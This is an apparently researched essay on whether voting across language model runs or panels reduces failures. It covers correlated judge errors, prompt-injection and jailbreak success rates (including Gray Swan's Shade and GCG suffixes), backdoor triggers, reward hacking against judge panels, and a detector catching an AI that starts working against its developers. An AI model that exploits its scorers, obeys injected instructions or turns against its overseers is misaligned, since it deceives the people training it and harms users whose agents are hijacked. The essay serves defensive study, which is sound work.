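Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, on 1,000 items. The majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 votes and limits any number of judges with that correlation to about 2.6. Groups of five judges were worth 1.96 votes on average.

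Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of questions. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the judges pick which of two hypotheses better explains something, and in RewardBench, they pick the better of two replies. The last column shows the results predicted if the judges err independently, roughly adjusted for how much people disagreed about each item where those data were available.

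| Questions | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was never meaningfully better than its best member, though identifying that member requires items with known answers. In the main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while Kohli's model of independent judges predicted fewer than one. On 29 of those items they all gave the same wrong answer, so 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong.

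Choosing judges from different companies did not remove the correlation between them. Each of the three most correlated pairs had judges from two different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly changed the results.

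For the main test, Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and on some of these the majority opinion may not be the only reasonable answer. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. By a similar calculation, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets that had human labels, so people also share mistakes, though apparently fewer.

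The same formula applies to repeated runs of one model. In Liu's data on Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature, two runs had a correlation of about 0.98, so no number of runs could be worth more than 1.02 votes. The tasks differ, but by this measure nine different models are clearly better than nine copies of one.

The effective number of votes measures how much the share of wrong votes varies, not how often the majority is wrong. The earlier system, which fails 20% of the time on one input in twenty and never elsewhere, has a correlation of 0.19 between its runs, so by the formula they can never be worth more than 5.2 votes. Yet enough runs would remove practically all of its failures, because no input has a failure probability above one half. Kohli's ceiling of 2.6 therefore indicates that the votes are redundant, but it doesn't limit how accurate the majority can be.

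### When every model is wrong

The co-failure rate, the share of inputs on which every member of a group is wrong, sets a firmer limit. A system that always returns one of its members' answers must be wrong on those inputs, whatever rule it uses to choose, so its accuracy cannot exceed one minus the co-failure rate. This limit applies to majority votes, weighted votes, and routers (programs that pick a model for each question). It doesn't apply to systems that can produce a new answer, for instance by having the models discuss the question.

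Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. Even a perfect selector among their answers could therefore have scored only 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

Real selectors are far from perfect. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen tried four routers, and the best achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which was indistinguishable from zero. One router used GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question, and it chose the strongest model every time. A question seems to contain little information about which model will get it right when the strongest one doesn't.

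People usually assess a group by the correlations between pairs of models, but these cannot reveal the co-failure rate. Here are two imaginary groups of three models, each tested on 1,000 questions:

| Number of questions | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each model is wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Each pair is wrong together | 40 | 40 |
| All three are wrong | 40 | 0 |
| Exactly two are wrong | 0 | 120 |
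| Exactly one is wrong | 180 | 60 |
| The majority is wrong | 40 | 120 |

Every model has the same accuracy and every pair has the same correlation, one third, so the formula gives both groups 1.8 effective votes. But the co-failure rate is 4% in the first group and zero in the second. The rate at which each pair fails together doesn't determine whether different pairs fail on the same questions.

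The last row contains a surprise. The second group has no co-failures, but its majority vote is wrong on 12% of questions, which is worse than any of its members. For three models, the majority's failure rate is

d₁₂ + d₁₃ + d₂₃ − 2β

where each d is the rate at which one pair fails together and β is the co-failure rate. With the pairwise rates fixed, a *higher* co-failure rate means that the vote fails less often, because the joint failures are concentrated on fewer questions. So a low co-failure rate leaves room for a good selector, but it does not make a majority vote safe.

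Pairwise correlations are even less informative for larger groups. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions, and each fails independently on 20% of the rest. Two models are both wrong on 8.8% of questions. Ten models are all wrong on almost exactly 5%, and adding more can't bring this co-failure rate below 5%. Statistical models that spread difficulty smoothly over the questions don't include a set of questions that every model fails, so their predicted co-failure rate falls toward zero as the group grows.

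Chen found signs of such a block. A smooth model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted a co-failure rate of 2.3%, less than half the actual 5.2%. A simpler version that used only the average correlation was accurate for pairs but underestimated the rate for the full group of 67 by a factor of about 2.5. The gap had appeared to be 32-fold before Chen corrected a mistake in calculating the correlations.

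These estimates rest on only 17 questions, and the true co-failure rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. A few of the 17 may also be grading errors. Chen regraded every answer after discovering that an earlier program misread answers from wordier models. Still, the pattern recurred in programming, where 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 hard problems.

The pattern did not recur on multiple-choice science questions, where at least one model got each of the 130 questions right. When Chen removed the options and asked 79 of the questions again, there were ten that no model got right. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. A low co-failure rate on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that any of the models can answer without guessing.

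### Where mixed groups do better

Chen also compared groups of different models with repeated samples from the best one. Chen drew the mixed groups from six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for samples from the best model. With three answers each, the mixed groups scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average than the best model's samples, and they scored higher in all 60 data splits that Chen tried. By the formula, three answers from different models were worth 1.6 independent votes, and three from the best model were worth 1.2. On the mathematics questions, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

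This result depends on the models being about equally good. When Chen formed every group of three from 15 models of very different quality, majority voting was on average 10 points worse than the group's best member on hard questions, and 2 points worse on easier ones. Two weak models can outvote a strong one. Similarly, removing a single judge from Kohli's panel improved accuracy in six cases out of nine.

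*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) presents a method for choosing a group of models that considers both their accuracy and how much their errors overlap, adding whichever model contributes the most new information. If models made independent errors, the best group would be the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a weaker model may be the better addition if it contributes information that the others lack. In the paper's example, four models from different companies, averaging 72% accuracy, answered a medical question correctly by voting, while a group of mostly GPT models, averaging 81%, got it wrong. One question proves little, but the method also beat strong alternatives that used the same number of models on two sets of exam questions and one of film reviews.

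They also proved that if every pair of models is equally correlated in a smooth model of difficulty, some error remains no matter how many models vote or how a program combines their votes. If each model is right 80% of the time and the hidden variables that determine their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error rate can't fall below about 12%.

Reducing the correlation may be less useful than it sounds. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that check the same claims, using 15 open-weight models from five families. The dangerous case is the one in which both accept a false claim, because then nothing looks wrong. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens at a rate of

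p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect if the models' errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If both models accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%.

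Mixing families had an even smaller measured effect. Gorbett and colleagues mostly read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, using simple classifiers trained to separate true claims from false ones. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, mixing families raised the rate slightly. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters a great deal, but the developer is a poor guide to which pairs will share fewer errors.

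A better guide is how often two or more of the candidate models fail on the same test questions. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did well by this measure because, although some failed together, a majority never did. Kohli's judges did badly, with a majority wrong on more than a quarter of the items in the main test. These counts apply to inputs like the ones in the test. They may greatly underestimate shared failures on inputs chosen by an attacker, since an attack that works on one model often works on others.

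## What happens when an attacker chooses the input?

Voting protects a system well against an attacker who keeps resubmitting an input that rarely works. But if the attacker finds an input that works on most runs, voting makes the attack slightly more reliable. Security then depends on how hard such an input is to find.

### Repeating an attack and improving it

Suppose an input makes a single run misbehave 1% of the time. An attacker who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the system instead takes the majority vote of three runs, each submission succeeds only 0.03% of the time, so 100 submissions have about a 3% chance. The attacker would need about 3,400 submissions to get back to 63%. In roughly 100 of those, one run would misbehave and be outvoted by the other two, which should give the operator plenty of warning.

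Suppose the attacker keeps changing the input until it causes misbehavior on 90% of runs. Majority voting then produces misbehavior 97.2% of the time with three runs and 99.1% of the time with five.

Voting can slow down the search for such an input. Suppose a change raises an input's success rate on a single run from 5% to 10%. Against a majority vote of three runs, the rate rises from about 0.7% to 2.8%, so an attacker needs many more tries to notice the improvement. But this helps only if the attacker has to search against the voting system. Someone with separate access to the same model can perfect the input on that model, then submit it to the voting system once.

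### How a one-in-a-million input becomes common

If one ordinary input in a million causes a failure, a system that receives a million inputs a day will fail about once a day. But an attacker who knows which input causes the failure can send it every time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example of this involving prompt injection, where someone hides an instruction in content that an agent will read. If such an email works, the attacker can send it to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises one of them.

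Finding the input may also take far fewer than a million tries. A six-digit combination lock has a million possible codes, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 60 tries. A model's replies can similarly show an attacker which attempts came closer to working.

### Success by number of attempts

AI companies now publish how often prompt injection succeeds after a given number of attempts, usually in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card includes a test by Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI systems. Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, selected because they worked on many models. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

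| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

If each attempt on Opus 5 succeeded independently 0.4% of the time, an attacker would succeed 3.9% of the time within ten attempts and 5.8% within fifteen, so persistence helps the attacker almost as much as independence predicts. Other companies' models did worse. Within fifteen attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 24% to 53% of the time against most.

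A fixed list of known attacks reveals little about an attacker who adapts. Gray Swan has also developed Shade, a program that learns to attack models. It made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios, having practised on the same scenarios beforehand. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results without extra safeguards, where "thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts:

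| Model | Earlier attacker: successful attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5, with thinking | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 3.61% | 29 of 40 | 84.94% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 0.15% | 4 of 40 | 40.30% | 40 of 40 |

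Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a forecast, because real attackers usually don't know the exact target and risk detection if they try repeatedly. Filters that inspect incoming content reduced the stronger attacker's success rate on Opus 5 with thinking to about 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

A vote among three copies of Opus 5 would have made almost no difference to the stronger attacker. For any p,

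3p² − 2p³ = (9p − 1)/8 + 2(1 − p)(p − 1/4)²

The last term is never negative, so if attacks succeed against a single run at an average rate of m, they succeed against a majority vote of three runs at an average rate of at least (9m − 1)/8. When m is 90.93%, this lower bound is 89.8%.

The effect of voting on the earlier attacker depends on how the successes were distributed across attacks, which the published averages don't show. If every attempt had the same 2.68% chance of success, three votes would have cut the success rate to 0.2%. If all the successes came from attacks that work three times in four, three votes would have raised it to 3.0%.

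Results also vary greatly by setting. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 attempts would be almost certain, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

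In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. Seven months later, the stronger Shade succeeded in most of its attempts on the newer Opus 5. The tests were not identical, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat zero successful attacks as proof of security, since the attacker may just have been weak.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Voting doesn't change the model's p(x) on an input, but longer reasoning can sometimes reduce it to below one half. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini by varying how much computation the models spent on reasoning.

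In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker controlled the passage and used it to push the model towards a particular wrong answer. In another test, the attacker hid instructions in a web page. In most of these cases, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose at first, apparently because the model needed a certain amount of computation to do what the attacker wanted.

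Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. An attacking program tried to obtain information related to a forbidden request, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers attribute this to loopholes, since a reworded request could have a legitimate purpose and answering it might not break the rules. If so, the model did nothing wrong in some of the cases counted as successful attacks.

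Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This is a useful improvement, but an attacker can overcome it by making about twice as many attempts. Zaremba and colleagues also found that attackers could sometimes induce a model to reason less, which made it easier to fool.

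Anthropic's newer results are less consistent. Against the stronger Shade, thinking roughly halved the attack success rate on Sonnet 5 but slightly raised it on Opus 5.

### One attack on several models

A group of different models is safer than copies of one model only if attacks that fool one member usually fail on most of the others. How often this happens varies widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. These attacks were a selected set, so they don't show how often attacks that work on Qwen also work on other models.

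Many attacks carry over from one model to another. Anthropic developed attacks on browser agents by testing them on Claude Opus 4.7, then tried them on newer models. With ten attempts in each of 110 environments, and without safeguards, the attacks worked at least once in 10 environments against Fable 5.1, 7 against Opus 5 and 2 against Sonnet 5. In the 10 environments where Fable 5.1 failed, 29 of the 100 attempts succeeded, 21 of them against older models that answer in its place when a filter flags a request. So attacks that carry over may work only some of the time, and voting could then still block many of them.

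Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested open models used as judges and found that up to 62.6% of attacks on one also worked on another. Suppose an attack that fools one model has a 62.6% chance of fooling each of the others, independently. It then fools a majority of three models 86% of the time, because it needs to fool only one of the other two, and a majority of five 85% of the time. If the chance of transfer is only 20%, the attack fools a majority of three 36% of the time and a majority of five 18% of the time. Even then, an attacker with ten such attacks would have about a 99% chance of fooling a majority of three with at least one of them.

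Maloyan also tested committees of judges. An attacking program inserted instructions into the text under review and refined them through repeated trials. It succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, but only 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. If every attack had the same 73.8% chance of success on each run, a majority vote of seven copies of Gemma would have done worse than a single copy, failing about 92% of the time.

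This is good evidence for mixed committees, but the comparison overstates their benefit. Gemma was the most vulnerable open model, and the proprietary models were generally harder to fool, so switching to a better single judge would also have reduced the attack's success rate. The gain for Gemma came from the other members outvoting it. Maloyan notes that the classical theorem on majority voting can't explain this gain, because it requires every voter to be right more than half the time.

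### Hidden triggers

An attacker who can interfere with a model's training can plant a backdoor instead of searching for a harmful input. A backdoor makes the model misbehave when the input contains a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase. Every copy of the model has the same backdoor, so if the trigger always works, p(x) is 1 on any input that contains it, and a vote among copies always fails.

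If the attacker tampered with only one of three separately trained models, the other two treat the trigger phrase as ordinary text and outvote the tampered model. The attacker would have to plant the same trigger in two models to control the majority. Jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to act against its safety training) are harder to outvote because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, some already work on many models, regardless of who trained them.

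Models can outvote a trigger only if most of them don't share it. Two models that different companies adapted from the same base model could both inherit its trigger, and poisoned text on the public web could end up in several companies' training data.

One advantage of outvoting a trigger is that nobody has to find it first. Maloyan tried to recover triggers planted in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, with full access to its weights. The search found substitute inputs that set off the hidden behaviour about 99% of the time, but it recovered only about 17% of the original triggers, just above the 14% baseline. Removing the triggers one by one would therefore be very difficult.

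### When training does the searching

Training can find harmful inputs or outputs without a human attacker. Developers often train a model to maximise the score that another model gives its answers. The scorer may be a language model used as a judge, or a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to predict how much they would like an answer. If some bad answers reliably get high scores, training will tend to find them, which researchers call reward hacking. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that the adversary could simply be stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training.

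Christiano had argued that an overseer who errs 1% of the time shifts an action's score by only about 0.01. This holds if the errors are random. But if the overseer always overrates one particular bad action, training is likely to settle on that action.

One possible remedy is a panel of judges, and researchers were already testing panels of reward models in 2023. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises two early studies, which found that panels often reduced reward hacking, especially if their members already differed before learning from people's preferences. But members with similar data and designs shared some errors, and a model could still exploit the errors that all of them made.

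Later work explains why. Suppose each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error, made up of a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is the judge's own. If the program averages the scores of J judges, the variance of the remaining error is

v = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

More judges reduce only the second term. Suppose a program generates K answers and picks the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab prove that this score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, if we ignore any error that is the same for every answer and large errors are about as rare as in a bell curve.

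Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between judges is 0.5. If the program searches through 100 answers, the limit is 3.03 for one judge, 2.40 for four and 2.15 for an unlimited number. If it searches through 10,000 answers, the limit for the unlimited panel rises to 3.03. So in this case, even an unlimited panel only squares the number of answers a search can go through before it reaches the same limit as with one judge.

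If all the judges overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores are exactly what they would be if the answer were that much better. Detecting this shared error therefore requires checking the answer against an outside standard, even when the judges agree.

In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were only about as useful as 1.5 independent ones. In a separate test on school mathematics, five judges scored 32 answers from a small model to each question. About 37% of the questions had at least one right answer among the 32, but the answer with the highest average score was right on 10%. Single judges did about three percentage points worse on average, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than a plain average.

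*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for training a model on the average of n reward models. If the reward models' errors have no common bias, the trained model approaches the best achievable result as n grows, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the errors share a bias, the trained model instead approaches the model that is best according to the biased average.

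*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried this with a panel of four language models from different developers, including the model being trained. Each estimated the probability that an answer was good, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities. This reward was smoother than a single judge's. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising.

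Judges can also wrongly reject good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a trained model picks up such errors if they follow a pattern. When the judges shared a doubt about some kind of answer, the model learned to refuse, and using a jury did not prevent this. This is probably because neural networks learn regular patterns more readily than random noise. Training may therefore teach the model the panel's persistent errors, even if the random ones average out.

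### Does alignment require robustness to adversarial inputs?

In an exchange with Christiano under his post *control and security*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, wrote that a security mindset is useful but that he hoped the control of AI would not literally depend on withstanding adversarial inputs.

Christiano replied that it depends on the adversary. He would be content with a system that withstands any adversary no smarter than the best AI the available computing power can produce. A much smarter one could always find a way in, just as a powerful enough human attacker can break into the building. Ordinary security holes are a problem because an attacker doesn't have to be smarter than the defender to use them.

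Dai didn't see how assuming that the adversary is no smarter than the best available AI made the problem easier. Dai knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove it secure, but that assumption is hard to state precisely enough to use in a proof. The other is to find the weaknesses before the attacker does, which fails if the attacker is even slightly better at finding them.

Christiano thought the only serious candidate was adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that cause failures and developers train the system on those inputs. Dai objected that other AIs might find kinds of weakness that the red team could not. A human also has to teach the red team what counts as a catastrophe, and a human may be unable to recognise some catastrophes.

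Christiano admitted that he was not close to a solution. He hoped to preserve the property that a system "is OK with high probability" on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. An attacker's search is one way of sampling inputs, so this would cover every attack that is easy enough to find. For inputs on which the system always fails, he proposed security amplification, which at best would remove weaknesses inherited from the human overseer, but not those the learning process introduced.

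A later comment in the discussion of *useful does not mean secure* is closer to Dai's hope. Assuming gradual AI progress, it argues that alignment needs very low failure rates, but not under adversarial pressure. For example, developers might rely on a detector to catch an AI that is starting to work against them. Nothing is trying to fool the detector at that stage, but if it fails by chance, the AI may become an adversary that is hard to correct.

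If that is right, voting would be very useful, because it removes chance failures. But the experiments with panels of judges weaken the argument wherever developers train a system against its own overseers. The training then creates adversarial pressure, even if nobody intends harm. An agent that reads messages from strangers needs robustness in any case, because some of them will be attackers.

FAR.AI's assessment similarly rates the risk that a system will exploit its overseers as high when the system learns from their scores, and as low to medium when it learns by imitation. It rates iterated amplification by imitation as medium. A model that queries copies of itself has an incentive to avoid queries that would make them fail, but it may also be very good at producing such queries, and one bad answer could spread through the rest of the work.

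## Can a persistent failure be turned into a random one?

A persistent failure becomes a random one if each voter gets a different version of the input and most versions don't cause the failure. For some mathematical functions this works perfectly, so a vote can recover the right answer even on an input where the program always fails. For images and text, only approximations exist, and they work much better against small changes and strange strings of characters than against a well-written manipulative request.

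Ordinary voting depends on p(x), the failure probability on the exact input x. If the system randomly changes the input before each run, the vote depends instead on the average failure probability across the changed versions. Suppose a prompt makes a model fail every time, but only 10% of its rewordings do. A majority vote over five runs on the original prompt always fails, but a vote over five runs on randomly chosen rewordings fails less than 1% of the time. This is why Meyerson and colleagues suggested rewording MAKER's prompts.

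Changing the input can also make failures more likely. If the model always handles the original well but fails on 60% of the rewordings, a majority vote over five rewordings fails 68% of the time.

### Programs that correct themselves

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to use a program that is right on most inputs to compute the right answer for any input, which they called self-correction. The MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* explain that this is useful in practice because highly optimised code tends to be complicated and therefore hard to trust.

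The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). One example is multiplying a number by 7 and keeping only the last three digits, which mathematicians call arithmetic modulo 1,000. Suppose a program P for this function errs on 5% of the 1,000 possible inputs, and 123 is one of them. To compute f(x) for x = 123, the corrector does the following:

1. Pick a random number r from 0 to 999.
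2. Run P on x + r and on r.
3. Compute P(x + r) − P(r).
4. Repeat with new values of r and return the most common result.

If P is right both times, step 3 gives f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x). With x = 123 and r = 500, P runs on 623 and 500 instead of 123, and should return 361 and 500. The difference is −139, or 861 modulo 1,000, which is the correct value of 7 × 123.

Since r is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 numbers, so is x + r. P is therefore wrong 5% of the time on r and 5% of the time on x + r, so at least one of the two answers is wrong at most 10% of the time. A majority vote over 15 trials fails at most about 3 times in 100,000, while running P directly on 123 fails every time, no matter how many votes are taken.

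This works because a single random query reveals nothing about x. An attacker can choose x but can't predict r, so choosing a bad x doesn't help. Subtracting one query from the other gives x, so the proof assumes that P treats each call separately. A malicious program that stored the previous call could compute x and then corrupt the second answer.

The method also needs an exact way to combine the answers. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how to do this for several functions. To multiply x by y, the corrector splits each number into two random parts and adds the four products, with a small adjustment if the parts overflow. If P errs on at most one input in 16, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time. By Warmbrand's formula, 166 rounds reduce the failure rate to below one in a million.

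Richard Lipton observed that the same idea works for polynomials, as Feigenbaum and Fortnow describe in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*. To evaluate a polynomial of degree d at a point x, the corrector draws a random line through x and runs P at d + 1 other points on the line. Each of these points is random on its own. Along the line, the polynomial has only one variable, so d + 1 values determine it completely, including its value at x. (The arithmetic takes place in a large enough finite field, a finite set of numbers that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.)

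One such polynomial is the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. For a 10 × 10 matrix it has degree 10, so each trial takes 11 queries. If P errs on 1% of matrices, a trial fails at most 11% of the time. P must err less often when a trial takes more queries, because the chance that at least one answer is wrong has to stay below one half.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also found a way to check that P is right on most inputs without a second, trusted program. The tester picks random numbers a and b and checks whether P(a + b) equals P(a) + P(b). A program that always returned zero would pass this check, so the tester also compares outputs for neighbouring inputs. For multiplication by 7, P(z + 1) should be 7 more than P(z). Warmbrand's tester for modular multiplication almost always accepts a program that errs on fewer than one input in 864 and almost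 always rejects one that errs on more than one in 16.

### Why self-correction is not a general solution

The claim in Warmbrand's abstract of a tester and corrector for "any given function" is too strong. A function is random-self-reducible if one can compute its value at any input x from its values at random points, each of which reveals nothing about x except the length of x. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik (1994) reported in *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility* that every self-corrector then known relied on some form of this property, but nobody knew whether every possible self-corrector must.

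Many important problems probably aren't random-self-reducible. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, are not random-self-reducible with queries chosen in advance unless the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes collapses to its third level, which most theorists don't expect. The proof doesn't cover reductions in which later queries depend on earlier answers.

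A random-self-reducible function has no especially bad inputs, since anyone who can compute it on most inputs can compute it on all of them. This property would be very useful for an AI agent's behaviour, but nobody knows how to replace an email with a set of random emails, have the agent answer those, and recover the answer to the original from its responses.

Self-correction also requires the program to be reliable on uniformly random inputs. For a language model, those would be random strings of characters, which are nothing like the text it was trained on, so a low failure rate in ordinary use would not be enough.

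### Adding noise to images

For image classifiers, a weaker kind of disguise still gives a mathematical guarantee. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture with a change too small for people to see. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, defend against this by classifying many copies of the picture, each with its own random noise, and returning the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

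A noisy picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so there is no need to combine different answers here. But the noise only partly hides the attacker's change. Noisy copies of the original and the altered picture have similar distributions, whereas in the linear example x + r has the same distribution for every x. The guarantee therefore weakens as the attacker's change gets larger.

Suppose the classifier gives the right label to a share p_A of the noisy copies, and the next most common label gets a share p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that the most likely label stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

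R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of the usual 255 steps each.

The same proof limits how far an attacker can raise the failure probability. If noisy copies of the original fail with probability p, then noisy copies of a picture altered by size s fail with probability at most

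Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + s/σ)

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and p is 1%. A change of size 0.5 can raise the failure probability to at most 9.2%, and a change of size 1 to at most 37%. The probability can't reach one half until the size is about 1.16, which is the radius R if all the failures go to the same wrong label. Within that radius, enough votes remove nearly all of the failures, even when an attacker chose the input. Voting alone can't limit p(x) in this way.

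The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works. Without further assumptions, the radius can't be larger, because with any bigger change the attacker could fool some classifier with the same shares.

More noise protects against larger changes but makes pictures harder to recognise. The table gives the results on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, using the best noise level for each size of change. "Certified" means the label is right and the proof covers every change up to that size.

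| Size of change | Noise level σ | Certified | Right without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

These classifiers had trained on noisy pictures. One trained only on clean pictures would not necessarily recognise the noisy copies.

A guarantee for a particular picture also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to estimate the shares from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which took 110 seconds, while returning a label without a guarantee took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. At the lowest noise level, with at most a 0.1% chance of returning the wrong winner of the vote, the program abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker could make it abstain more often by altering pictures so that two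 labels were about equally likely.

The method isn't limited to images or Gaussian noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes it and applies it to training data in which an attacker has changed some of the labels. But each guarantee covers only changes that are small by some chosen measure.

### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to jailbreaks, mainly GCG, which adds a meaningless-looking string of characters to a harmful request. A program finds the string by making small changes and keeping those that bring the model closer to complying. Changing a few characters of the finished string often makes it useless.

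SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a separate check decides which answers are jailbroken. SmoothLLM returns a random answer from the majority. Without a defence, GCG's success rate was 98% against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two open-weight models of the time. With more than six copies and randomly replaced characters, the rate fell below 1% for both models.

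Robey and colleagues also calculate the defence's chance of success by applying the ordinary majority formula to the chance that an altered copy still works as a jailbreak. They assume that an attack always works if fewer than k characters of the added string change and never works if k or more do.

The result depends heavily on k, the number of characters in the added string that must change to break the attack. In the paper's average Llama 2 prompt, 95 of the 168 characters belonged to that string. Changing 10% of the prompt replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the string on average. If five changes are enough to break the attack, it fails on 99% of the copies. If it takes 12, the attack still works on about 91% of them, and a vote among ten copies fails to stop it about 99.9% of the time.

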